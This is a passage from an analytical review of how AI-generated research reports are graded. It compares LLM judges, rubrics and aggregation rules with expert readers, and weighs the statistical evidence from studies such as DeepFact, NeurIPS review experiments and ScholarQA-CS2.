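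Another of Zhang's checks suggests that the format of the judge's reply matters more than splitting the answer. The judge had to assess the answer as a whole but fill in the form used for answer splitting, which has fields for supported and unsupported claims.

| Instruction and form | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whole, usual form | 88% | 72% |
| Judge whole, claim-list form | 80% | 62% |
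| Split the answer, claim-list form | 78% | 58% |

Most of the gap appeared even when judges weren't told to split the answer. The usual form for judging whole answers has a field for "unsupported or missing points", but no field on the claim-list form mentions missing points. Judges may notice omissions mainly when the form has a field for them. This is tentative because the drop is only four or five answers per judge, and Zhang didn't test splitting answers with a field for missing points.

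*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

For short answers, these experiments support splitting the reference when omissions should count and somebody has checked that everything in the reference is needed. Splitting the answer is better suited to finding false statements, but its advantage over judging the whole answer was at most 3.25 points, so the list of checked claims it produces may be a better reason to use it. Judging the whole answer makes sense when a short answer needs only an overall verdict or when omissions are easy to see. Showing the judge one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric made no consistent difference to accuracy, so the choice can depend on cost and the halo effect. Wording alone had its clearest effect in the essay study, where full guidelines helped when the judge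 gave a single score and usually hurt when it gave several.

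## How reliable expert readers are

Many accuracy figures for automatic judges measure how often the judge matches human verdicts. If those verdicts are often wrong, a judge that disagrees with them may be more accurate than its score suggests, and one that agrees may be repeating the same mistakes. The figures are therefore only meaningful if we know how often a qualified reader is right. Agreement between two qualified readers also matters and is easier to measure, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy.

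### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues hid test claims among the claims that specialists checked, to measure how often the specialists were right. The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, and each had published in the area as first author. They wrote research questions, AI systems wrote reports in response, and each specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. They judged about 40 claims per report, mostly ones central to the argument or flagged by an AI checker. They knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

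About a quarter of the claims were tests. The researchers made each unsupported test by altering a real sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier, so they could be sure it was wrong without researching the subject. The supported tests were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that the cited source clearly confirmed. The researchers planned to have one supported test for every four unsupported ones.

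Working alone, the experts got 87 of the 143 tests in the final set right, or 60.8%. Because 120 of the tests had been altered, this figure mostly measures how well experts detect planted errors. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored at least 80%. If the experts accepted all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 of the 120 altered ones, or 53%.

The unaltered claims in the test set were wrong less often, with 27% unsupported. An expert who accepted every supported claim and caught 53% of the unsupported ones would judge about 87% of these claims correctly but miss nearly half of the errors.

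Adding a second expert may not help much. In a pilot, people whose specialty differed even slightly from a report's subject were slower and less accurate, and they often deferred to the main annotator. Their agreement made the labels look more reliable without making them more correct. Attention also faded over long sessions.

### Auditing evidence from an AI system

Huang and colleagues then changed the experts' task from labelling claims to settling disputes. The procedure has five steps:

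1. The experts label every claim alone, which produces the first version of the benchmark.
2. An AI verifier checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with reasons and evidence.
3. The expert compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label only if the verifier's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and only then does the verifier get its score.
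5. A stronger verifier challenges the new version.

The researchers didn't tell the experts how good each verifier was, and warned them that both the verifier and their own earlier labels contained mistakes. The labels can still be revised, which is also one way to handle standards that drift over time.

| Round | AI verifier | Experts' accuracy on hidden tests | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
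|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

SmolAgents is a general-purpose search agent. DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own verifier. It reads the whole report for context, searches widely, and then queries each document it finds in detail.

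The experts may have improved because they saw better evidence, or because they deferred to a machine that was usually right. Huang and colleagues sort the test claims by who was right before and after an audit. Their percentages add up to a final accuracy of 80.4%, so they evidently describe round 1. Converted into numbers of claims, they are:

| Before the audit | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
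|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the verifier right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The verifier alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims (72.7%). The experts scored 80.4%, which they could not have reached by copying all its verdicts. They accepted 80% of its good corrections and only 17% of its bad ones. This strongly suggests that in round 1 they mostly judged the evidence on its merits.

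Deference is harder to rule out in the later rounds, because blindly following a stronger verifier would also have raised the experts' accuracy. Some of the gain may also come from the extra time, since the experts returned to the same claims several times and no comparison group rechecked the claims without AI help.

A separate check limits how much of the experts' agreement with the verifier deference can explain. The verifier, DeepFact-Eval, gave verdicts that differed from 90 of 200 expert labels sampled from an older dataset, ExpertQA. Experts relabelled 30 of the disputed claims without seeing the old label or the verifier's verdict, and their new labels matched the verdict on 28. They could use search engines and language models. Nobody rechecked the claims on which the verifier and the old labels agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have gone unnoticed.

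About a month after the audits, the experts judged ordinary claims again and made the same decision 92.7% of the time. But they could see all the verifiers' verdicts and reasons, so this is a weak test of their own consistency.

For individual claims, an expert who has weighed competing evidence is a much better standard than one who worked alone. But errors survive when the expert and the verifier both miss them, and such errors made up 16 of the 28 mistakes remaining after round 1.

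### How far people agree on a grade

Researchers usually measure how closely graders agree, because a grade for a whole piece of work has no right answer to check it against. Much of this research comes from education and compares holistic scoring, which gives one overall grade, with analytic scoring, which rates several qualities separately.

The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) takes a rule of thumb from a commonly used 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby. Analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging individuals, while holistic ones seem easier and cheaper for large assessments that only need results for a population. By that rule, a city deciding whether to trust one bus report should prefer analytic scoring, but a company tracking the average quality of thousands of reports might not need it.

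*A review of rubric use in higher education* found that graders who use rubrics tend to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, but it called for more rigorous research. *Analytic or holistic* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) notes that agreement between teachers is low in Sweden, where grades help decide who gets into upper-secondary school and university, and that earlier attempts to increase agreement had failed.

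Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, compared the two approaches directly:

| Measure | Analytic | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 66% | 46% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Analytic grading did better on all three measures, but the difference in rankings is tiny. The holistic graders largely agreed on which students had done better and disagreed mainly on what grades they deserved. If the same is true of research reports, analytic grading helps most when the grade itself matters, such as when a report must pass a threshold, and less when someone only wants to know which report is better.

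Undergraduate theses are closer to research reports than most schoolwork. According to *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason* (2024), an interview study of ten examiners, researchers widely accept that common criteria don't produce consistent grades for theses. Examiners' grades depend on how they understand the rubric and what they think makes a good thesis.

Splitting a grade also doesn't guarantee that the part-scores are independent, because people are prone to the halo effect too. In the bus report, clear prose and neat charts might raise the score for evidence, even though they don't make the pollution figures more accurate. By the formula for correlated criteria, six part-scores whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.7 independent ones. Giving each part to a different reader would reduce the correlation but require more readers.

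### Two committees reviewing the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has run large experiments on expert agreement. In 2014, it sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, reanalyses the results. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports the results.

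| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with different decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Different decisions expected by chance | 39% | 35% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | about 50% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but mainly because both rejected most of them. After correcting for chance, agreement was about a third of the way from random to perfect (a kappa of 0.33 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021). About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. In 2014, each committee had at least three reviewers for every paper and an area chair to oversee the decision, which is more people than most benchmarks use to grade a report.

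To see where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). With leniency removed, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

Averaging should reduce the effect of these personal opinions. If they were independent, the averages of two committees of three should have a correlation of

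1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27 ÷ 3) = 0.75.

The observed figure was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence consider it consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviewers. Averaging therefore seems to have helped less than it should have. This may be because reviewers discussed the papers, which would make opinions within a committee less independent.

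Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the scores predicted a paper's citations over the next seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which would weaken any correlation, and citations are a flawed measure of quality. Still, the result suggests that experts are more reliable at separating weak reports from competent ones than at ranking the competent ones. Experts also often disagree about which of two AI-written reports they prefer.

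Higher agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Similarly, two graders who both reward length will agree about padded reports.

### Combining ratings by formula or by judgment

After a reader rates the parts of a report, someone has to combine the ratings into a grade. Psychologists have long compared two ways of doing this. Mechanical combination applies the same formula to every case, while holistic (or "clinical") combination leaves the weighing to an expert. Earlier reviews, including one by Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered many fields and mostly favoured formulas.

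*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants and students. In each study, experts and a formula used similar information to predict how well the same kind of people would do. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
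|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas did better even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had extra information. However, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for formulas that fit their original data too closely, and the experts' figure for other academic achievement is less certain because it comes from only 161 students.

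Even formulas that gave every rating equal weight beat the experts in all eight of the samples that used them. A rubric whose weights are only roughly right may therefore still combine ratings better than an expert does.

Kuncel and colleagues attribute much of the experts' disadvantage to inconsistency. An expert may weigh interviews heavily for one applicant and very little for the next. A formula built from an expert's past judgments usually predicts better than the expert, because it applies the expert's average weights every time. A reader of bus reports might likewise treat battery replacement as decisive in one report and forget about it in another.

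These results apply only partly to research reports. Employers can eventually observe job performance, but there is usually no later outcome to check a report's grade against. An average also lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, which is reasonable when judging an applicant but not when judging an argument that depends on a false premise. The evidence supports applying one rule consistently, but doesn't show that the rule should be an average.

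### Rating the parts first

One compromise is to keep the expert's overall judgment but delay it. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) proposes this for business decisions. Decision-makers first choose a handful of qualities to assess, then rate each one separately, using only the evidence about that quality. They discuss the overall decision only after they can see all the ratings, unless they discover something that settles the matter, such as accounting fraud.

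The delay is meant to counter readers' tendency to form an early impression and interpret later evidence to fit it. A reader who likes the bus report's summary may overlook the weak link between buses and asthma, but will find it harder to ignore after writing down a low score for it.

The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman was in the Israeli army and found that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' performance poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall rating. An intuitive rating that interviewers gave after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

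Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because criteria can interact. They prefer to assess make-or-break questions first. For the bus report, these might be whether the savings exceed the extra purchase price and whether the buses can complete their routes. This advice conflicts with the results on formulas, which suggest that predictions usually get worse when experts adjust the weights from case to case. There is also little direct evidence for the business version. A venture capital firm that adopted it said it saved time and improved several decisions, but the firm had no quantitative results.

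### Qualities that no list contains

A holistic reader can respond to things that nobody thought to list, such as an original idea or a missing alternative. A flaw in a fixed list also affects every report it applies to. If the list gives no credit for recommending that buses be leased, every report that recommends this loses points, whereas some readers probably wouldn't penalise it. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argue for keeping a subjective element in peer review, because variation between reviewers can prevent one type of paper from being rejected every time.

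Research on prediction gives little support to the argument that experts see something valuable that a formula misses. If they did, their judgments should improve predictions already made with the formula. Kuncel and colleagues report that this extra contribution is typically zero or very small. There are exceptions, including a 1964 sample in which faculty ratings predicted students' achievement better than a formula did (0.74 against 0.54), but it had only 38 students. The army interviewers' delayed intuition also added some predictive value.

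However, much of the information in those studies already came as test scores and ratings, while a reader of a report has to find out what matters. Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. A holistic reader may therefore be more useful for noticing problems than for deciding how much each should count. In the planted-fault experiments, AI judges that read everything at once did better on some faults that only the context revealed, which is consistent with this.

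The personal opinions in the NeurIPS scores could be insight or noise. Among accepted papers, the scores were not linked to citations. This is only weak evidence against insight, because averaging the scores would dilute anything that only one reviewer had noticed.

Expert readers help the grader more when they can say what they noticed. If a reader points out that a report on electric buses ignores battery replacement, the grader can add that item to the list of things to check and look for it in every other report. The grader can't check a remark that the report "feels shallow". Researchers could test whether such impressions contain real insight by recording them alongside the ratings of each part and seeing whether they help predict which reports later turn out to contain serious errors.

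## How closely structured grades match expert readers

Researchers test automatic graders mainly against expert readers, even though experts make mistakes and often disagree. They measure agreement at three levels: whether a report meets one criterion, how good one report is compared with another, and how a set of AI systems ranks over many reports. Good agreement at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. Random errors partly cancel out over many reports, so a judge that often misjudges single criteria can still rank systems correctly. But experts may reject the grades of a judge that gets nearly every criterion right if the scoring formula gives too much weight to things they don't care about.

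### Verdicts on single criteria

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 human-written criteria for 101 research tasks. Nine annotators and three language models judged 303 reports from three AI systems, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For yes-or-no grading, the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as not satisfied.

Huang, Yan and colleagues made a similar comparison for *DRBench Pro*, which grades reports on whether they cover the relationships between pairs of linked Wikipedia subjects. The comparison used 3,695 verdicts on 12 reports. The table gives each judge's macro-F1 against the human labels, with ranges across the three AI systems that wrote the reports.

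| Criteria | Judge | Yes or no | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people for each task | GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Generated from Wikipedia links | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on the second set, so the difference must come from the criteria, the reports or the human labels. The criteria probably explain much of it. It is fairly easy to check whether a report mentions a particular relationship. Many of the criteria that Sharma and colleagues collected are harder to judge, such as whether a report combines its sources into a conclusion or meets a need not stated in the task. A high score at this level may therefore mean only that a benchmark's criteria are easy to judge.

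Partial credit lowered every judge's agreement with people. Some of the drop comes from having three possible verdicts instead of two, because random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. But on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, Gemini's best result on the human-written criteria still fell from 0.52 to 0.35, so judges and people also disagree more about what counts as partly meeting a criterion. The three AI systems ranked in the same order with and without partial credit.

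Agreement also depends on how the criteria are worded. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to their criteria raised Gemini's macro-F1 on yes-or-no verdicts by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. They suggest that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. The annotators probably judged against the original wording. If so, agreement would fall because Gemini was answering a different question.

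Experts sometimes prefer rubrics generated by a language model to those written by people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank three rubrics for each of 25 computer-science questions. Rubrics that a language model built by pooling points from several reports won 70% of their comparisons. Those based on a language model's own knowledge won 40%, and those written by people won 28%. The test measured which rubrics the experts preferred, not whether a judge would apply those rubrics more accurately.

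Hwang and colleagues also compared a judge with 15 researchers on 80 claims and their citations. The judge and the researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected. Across the 80 claims, the judge's share of supported claims would therefore be about 20 percentage points higher than the researchers'.

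It also matters who the experts are. Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong science or technical background who is skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. Their experts worked only on topics they knew but weren't necessarily specialists. The tests with hidden claims showed that even specialists miss many errors when they check claims alone.

### Changing only the aggregation rule

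Huang, Yan and colleagues separately tested how verdicts are turned into grades. Three experts rated 72 reports, written by six AI systems on 12 questions, for breadth, depth and overall quality on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then combined the same verdicts using different rules and compared the resulting grades with the experts' average ratings. Because the verdicts stayed the same, a more careful reading by the judge could not explain why one rule did better than another.

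They compared three rules for overall quality. The flat count is the share of all criteria that the report meets. The level-balanced score is the average of the separate shares for links one, two and three steps from the starting article. The tree-based score is the benchmark's own combination of breadth and depth. The last column converts Kendall's correlation into the number of pairs, out of the 15 for each question, that a rule would order as the experts did if there were no ties.

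| Rule | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the experts' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat count | 0.597 | 0.508 | 11.3 of 15 |
| Level-balanced | 0.718 | 0.615 | 12.1 of 15 |
| Tree-based | 0.833 | 0.751 | 13.1 of 15 |

About half of the improvement comes from balancing the levels. The flat count gives four-fifths of its weight to links in the third step, and the level-balanced score reduces this to a third. Ordinary weights could produce the same balance without a recursive formula.

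Agreement with the experts also depends on how the tree-based score uses the connections between links. Removing the penalty for gaps in a chain lowered the Spearman correlation with the experts' depth ratings from 0.813 to 0.761. Giving no direct credit for links that have others below them lowered it to 0.678. For breadth, ignoring everything below the top links lowered the correlation from 0.777 to 0.714.

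A scoring rule can also be too coarse to tell reports apart. One alternative rule for scoring breadth counted a research direction as covered if the report met any criterion in it. This rule gave equal scores to 26% of report pairs, compared with 0.6% for the tree-based rule.

Each correlation covers only six reports and each average only 12 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The experts also rated breadth and depth, which may have drawn their overall ratings towards the qualities the formula measures. Even so, the results are unusually direct evidence that a tree can improve a grade, though only for rubric trees built before grading, not for claim trees extracted from a report.

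### A lead of two pairs out of 80

Wu and colleagues compared their *CompareDR* method with one reviewer's preferences in 80 pairs of reports, two pairs for each of 40 questions. The reviewer didn't know which systems had written the reports and could choose either report or a tie. In direct reading, a language model compares the two full reports without graphs or fixed criteria. OpenRS, an existing method, generates new criteria for each pair based on both reports.

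| Method | Preferences matched | Agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69 | 86.25% | 77.5–93.75% |
| Direct reading | 67 | 83.75% | 76.25–91.25% |
| Full method with summaries in place of graphs | 67 | 83.75% | |
| Pairwise comparisons only | 66 | 82.5% | |
| OpenRS | 63 | 78.75% | 68.75–87.5% |
| Separate ratings only | 62 | 77.5% | |
| Original benchmarks' protocols | 51 | 63.75% | 52.5–73.75% |

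The full method beat direct reading by two pairs, a gap that chance could easily explain. Suppose only one method was right on each of eight pairs, the full method on five and direct reading on three. Two equally good methods would split at least this unevenly 73% of the time. Even if they differed on only two pairs and the full method was right on both, one of two equally good methods would be right on both half the time.

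The overlap between the two intervals in the table doesn't show whether one method is better, because both methods judged the same pairs and the same ones were probably difficult for both. The proper comparison is an interval for the difference between the methods. Wu and colleagues calculated one by resampling the questions 10,000 times, keeping both pairs from a question together, and it ran from −3.75 to 8.75 percentage points. The full method could be clearly better, equally good or slightly worse.

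A larger test could show whether one method is more accurate than the other. If the true difference were 2.5 percentage points and only one of the methods were right on 10% of pairs, the test would need about 600 pairs for a typical 95% interval to exclude zero.

The effects of the other components are just as hard to separate. With summaries in place of graphs, the method matched the experts on two fewer pairs, and dropping the source checks from the final scoring did not reduce the number of matches. The interval for the full method's difference from OpenRS, −2.5 to 16.25 points, also includes zero. Someone who only wants to know which report a reader would prefer has little reason to use the graphs or source checks, though these results don't show that they are useless.

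The full method usually picked the same winner as the reviewer, but it failed to identify ties. Of the 73 pairs where the reviewer preferred one report, it chose the same one in 69 (95%). The reviewer judged the reports equally useful in the other seven pairs, and the method called none of these a tie.

It also agreed less with the reviewer on particular qualities than on the overall preference:

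- Reasoning: 78.75%
- Synthesis: 72.5%
- Readability: 67.5%
- Responsiveness: 65%
- Evidence: 58.75%

The method is therefore more reliable for choosing the better report than for explaining why it is better. It is weakest at grading evidence, although checking evidence is one of the main reasons to split a report into claims.

All the preferences came from a single member of the project team, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. The pairs also came from a different set of reports than the published ranking. In the test set, LongCat scored 68.77 and OpenAI scored 84.12, whereas the two are almost level in the published ranking. The 86.25% figure is therefore little evidence of whether the method can separate the top two systems.

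### Rubrics written for each task

Falck and colleagues tested whether a model grades attempts to reproduce a figure better with a rubric written for the specific task than with general instructions. They compared their rubric-based judge with the same model using one fixed prompt, similar to the instructions given to human experts. The experts had or were working towards a PhD, and each ranked six attempts at a task without knowing which AI system had made them.

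The researchers used the ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, because the other tasks couldn't show which judge's grades were closer to people's. The table gives the average Kendall correlations.

| Rankings compared | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge with task rubrics and experts | 0.19 |
| Judge with fixed prompt and experts | 0.15 |
| Two experts | 0.30 |
| Two runs of the judge with task rubrics | 0.66 |
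| Two runs of the judge with fixed prompt | 0.46 |

The 0.04 advantage in agreement with experts amounts to ordering about one more pair correctly in every 50. With only ten tasks, it could easily be due to chance. All the correlations with experts are probably lower than they would be on ordinary tasks, because the selection favoured disputed cases.

The gain in consistency is much clearer. Averaging three readings with the task rubrics left about as little noise as averaging eight with the fixed prompt. This helps when training an AI system, which was the researchers' purpose, because random rewards make learning unstable. However, a consistent judge can still give higher scores to the wrong attempts.

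Agreement was better when the judge's ratings were far apart. In a second study, Falck and colleagues chose 41 attempts by their own AI system that the judge had rated far above attempts by Claude and Codex. Experts ranked the chosen attempt first in 29 of 41 cases (71%), while chance would give a third. This supports the judge's verdicts in clear cases, but doesn't show that experts prefer the system on average.

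### From single reports to a ranking of systems

Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, studied all three levels with the institute's own benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2. It grades answers to computer-science questions by averaging four measures:

- Answer recall is the share of required points that the report covers.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
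- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The first measure starts from the expected content and the other three start from the report, so the benchmark combines the two kinds of decomposition.

Experts read three reports on the same question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. The reports came from six AI systems. The 200 questions produced 600 pairs of reports, and two experts judged each pair.

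The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs, but with three possible verdicts, chance explains much of this agreement. If both experts used each verdict equally often, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be 0.33. If both used ties less often, chance agreement would be higher and kappa lower.

The strict treatment of ties also lowers the figure. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if a tie against a win earns half credit. Half credit could raise agreement from 55.0% to at most 77.5%, so they may have given full credit. In that case, the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of the pairs.

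The benchmark's score agreed with the experts on 51.6% of all pairs and on 62.4% of the pairs where both experts agreed. The Kendall correlation was 0.25 for single reports and 0.40 for the ranking of systems.

Systems are easier to rank than individual reports because averaging over many questions reduces the effect of errors. Suppose the better of two systems gets the higher score on 60% of questions, with independent errors. Over 101 questions, it would score higher on most of them about 98% of the time. A score that is unreliable for one report can still be useful for choosing between systems.

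Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same system. Elicit, a research assistant, came second by score but fifth in the experts' ranking. The two final rankings put 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order, and three of the four reversals involve Elicit. The researchers had reformatted all the reports to look alike, and they suspect that this made Elicit's harder to read. With only six systems, a single one can greatly change the correlation between the rankings, which rises from 0.40 to 0.70 without Elicit. The researchers excluded Elicit after seeing the disagreement, though, so 0.70 may be too optimistic.

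Agreement also depends on which systems take part:

| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Score and expert agree |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| One good, one average and one poor | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same method's agreement with experts ranges from 43.4% to 83.7% across the rows. Some other benchmarks that compared three or four systems report agreement between experts of 68% to 84%, but this may only mean that their reports were easier to tell apart. The 86.25% for *CompareDR* and the 51.6% here don't show which grader is better, because they may also reflect how easy the reports were to tell apart. Agreement is worst for the leading products, which are the ones buyers usually want to choose between.

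Hwang and colleagues repeated the grading with several language models, and agreement with experts varied little, from 51.5% to 57.1%. The models' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, so a second model wouldn't have been much of an independent check.

Wu and colleagues used different judge models to grade four systems on 20 questions. DeepSeek gave the same ranking as GPT-5.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro put LongCat above OpenAI and Claude, which lowered its Spearman correlation with GPT-5.5's ranking to 0.40. Wu and colleagues didn't compare any of these rankings with a human ranking.

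### Testing each measure against the matching human rating

An expert's overall preference between reports is a poor test of any single measure. Hwang and colleagues showed this by asking experts to rate each report on the benchmark's four measures as well as choose a favourite. "Near experts" chose questions close to their own field, which produced 60 pairs of reports. "Deep experts" wrote questions about topics they knew in depth, usually from their own research, which produced 75 pairs. The table shows how often each of the benchmark's scores agreed with the experts' preferences and with their ratings on the same measure.

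| Score | Near experts' preferences | Near experts' ratings | Deep experts' preferences | Deep experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

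Answer recall matched the experts' ratings of coverage about 60% of the time. It matched their preferences less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing among three equally common verdicts. It partly measured coverage, as intended, but the experts were choosing their favourites for other reasons. A developer who tested it only against preferences might have thought it useless and removed it.

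Separate ratings didn't improve agreement for every measure, since citation precision agreed with them about as often as with preferences. Some of the disagreement arose because the experts picked five to eight central claims from each report, while the judge checked a different selection. The earlier test with 80 claims avoided this problem by giving the judge and the researchers the same claims.

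The extra ratings are expensive. Each comparison of three reports took 90 minutes, about twice as long as choosing medals alone.

### How well the expert knows the subject

Hwang and colleagues conclude that language-model judges resemble near experts more than deep experts. The benchmark's overall score matched 65.0% of the near experts' preferences and 57.3% of the deep experts'. The conclusion is plausible because someone who has worked on a topic for years may notice omissions that a general researcher wouldn't.

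However, the evidence for it is weak. The difference and its standard error are both about 8 percentage points, and the standard error calculation treats all the pairs as independent, although they come in groups of three. The questions also differed, a fifth expert joined the second group, and another system replaced Elicit. On answer relevance, the score agreed more with the deep experts' ratings than with the near experts'.

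A follow-up gives better evidence that subject knowledge affects how experts respond to a model's verdicts. The researchers revisited 151 cases where experts and the model disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, and showed experts the model's reasons where it had given any. Near and deep experts kept their own verdict at similar rates (15% to 17%), but near experts switched to the model's verdict more often, while deep experts more often called the question subjective.

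When experts see a judge's reasons before their agreement with it is measured, the result may partly reflect deference. Experts can also be right to change their verdicts, as they often were when specialists audited claims with an AI verifier. Recording each expert's verdict before they see the reasons, and any later change separately, distinguishes independent agreement from agreement reached after seeing them.

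The right expert also depends on the purpose of the grade. Hwang and colleagues recommend specialists for measures that need detailed knowledge, and near experts for a judge meant to predict what a general user would think. For the bus report, a transport engineer could say whether the range figures are realistic, but a city council member could better assess whether the report is useful for the decision.

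### Experts who want different things

The five experts in the ScholarQA-CS2 study weighed qualities differently. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. The experts also differed in how much they valued organisation and other aspects of the writing.

Two experts can agree completely about what is in a report and still prefer different ones. Suppose that two reports on electric buses get these ratings out of 5 from both experts:

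| | Evidence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Report X | 5 | 2 |
| Report Y | 3 | 4 |

The first expert gives evidence 70% of the weight, so X wins by 4.1 to 3.3. The second gives completeness 70%, so Y wins by 3.7 to 2.9. A formula with equal weights gives both reports 3.5, which matches neither expert's ranking even though every rating is correct.

Comparing ratings on each criterion can show where a disagreement between a judge and the experts comes from. If the judge matches the experts on evidence and completeness but not on overall preference, the rubric probably weights the criteria badly or leaves out a quality. If the judge doesn't match them on evidence, it may be misreading reports, the criterion may be vague, or the experts may be wrong. A single figure for overall agreement can't distinguish these cases.

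A judge can also agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other. Suppose that each expert's rating is a shared view of the report plus an independent personal opinion, and that these opinions vary equally for all experts. If two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.36, a judge that captured only the shared view would have a correlation of √0.36 = 0.60 with each of them. So the ScholarQA-CS2 score may not be close to the best possible, even though it agreed with experts almost as often as they agreed with each other.

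Averaging several experts' judgments shows their shared view, which is useful for ranking systems for a large group of similar readers but less useful for a reader whose priorities differ from the group's. A grader can instead report separate verdicts on evidence, completeness and the other qualities, and let each reader choose the weights. A city with a tight budget could then give more weight to whether a report's cost calculation is complete, while its health department could give more weight to the evidence about pollution.

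## When the criteria or their meaning change

If a system's reports score 70 in March and 75 in September, the higher score shows improvement only if the grader applied the same standard both times. Rubric drift is a change in that standard, either in the criteria or in how a judge applies the same wording. The term covers four kinds of change, and one criterion from the bus rubric can illustrate them all: "The report accounts for the cost of replacing the batteries."

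- **Revision:** graders change the criterion after reading some reports. They start by failing every report that gives no replacement price. Then they read the report that recommends leasing, where the yearly fee includes the batteries, and decide that it should pass.
- **Reinterpretation:** the wording stays the same, but a new model takes over as judge. The old judge passed any report that mentioned that batteries wear out. The new one passes only reports that include a sum in the lifetime cost.
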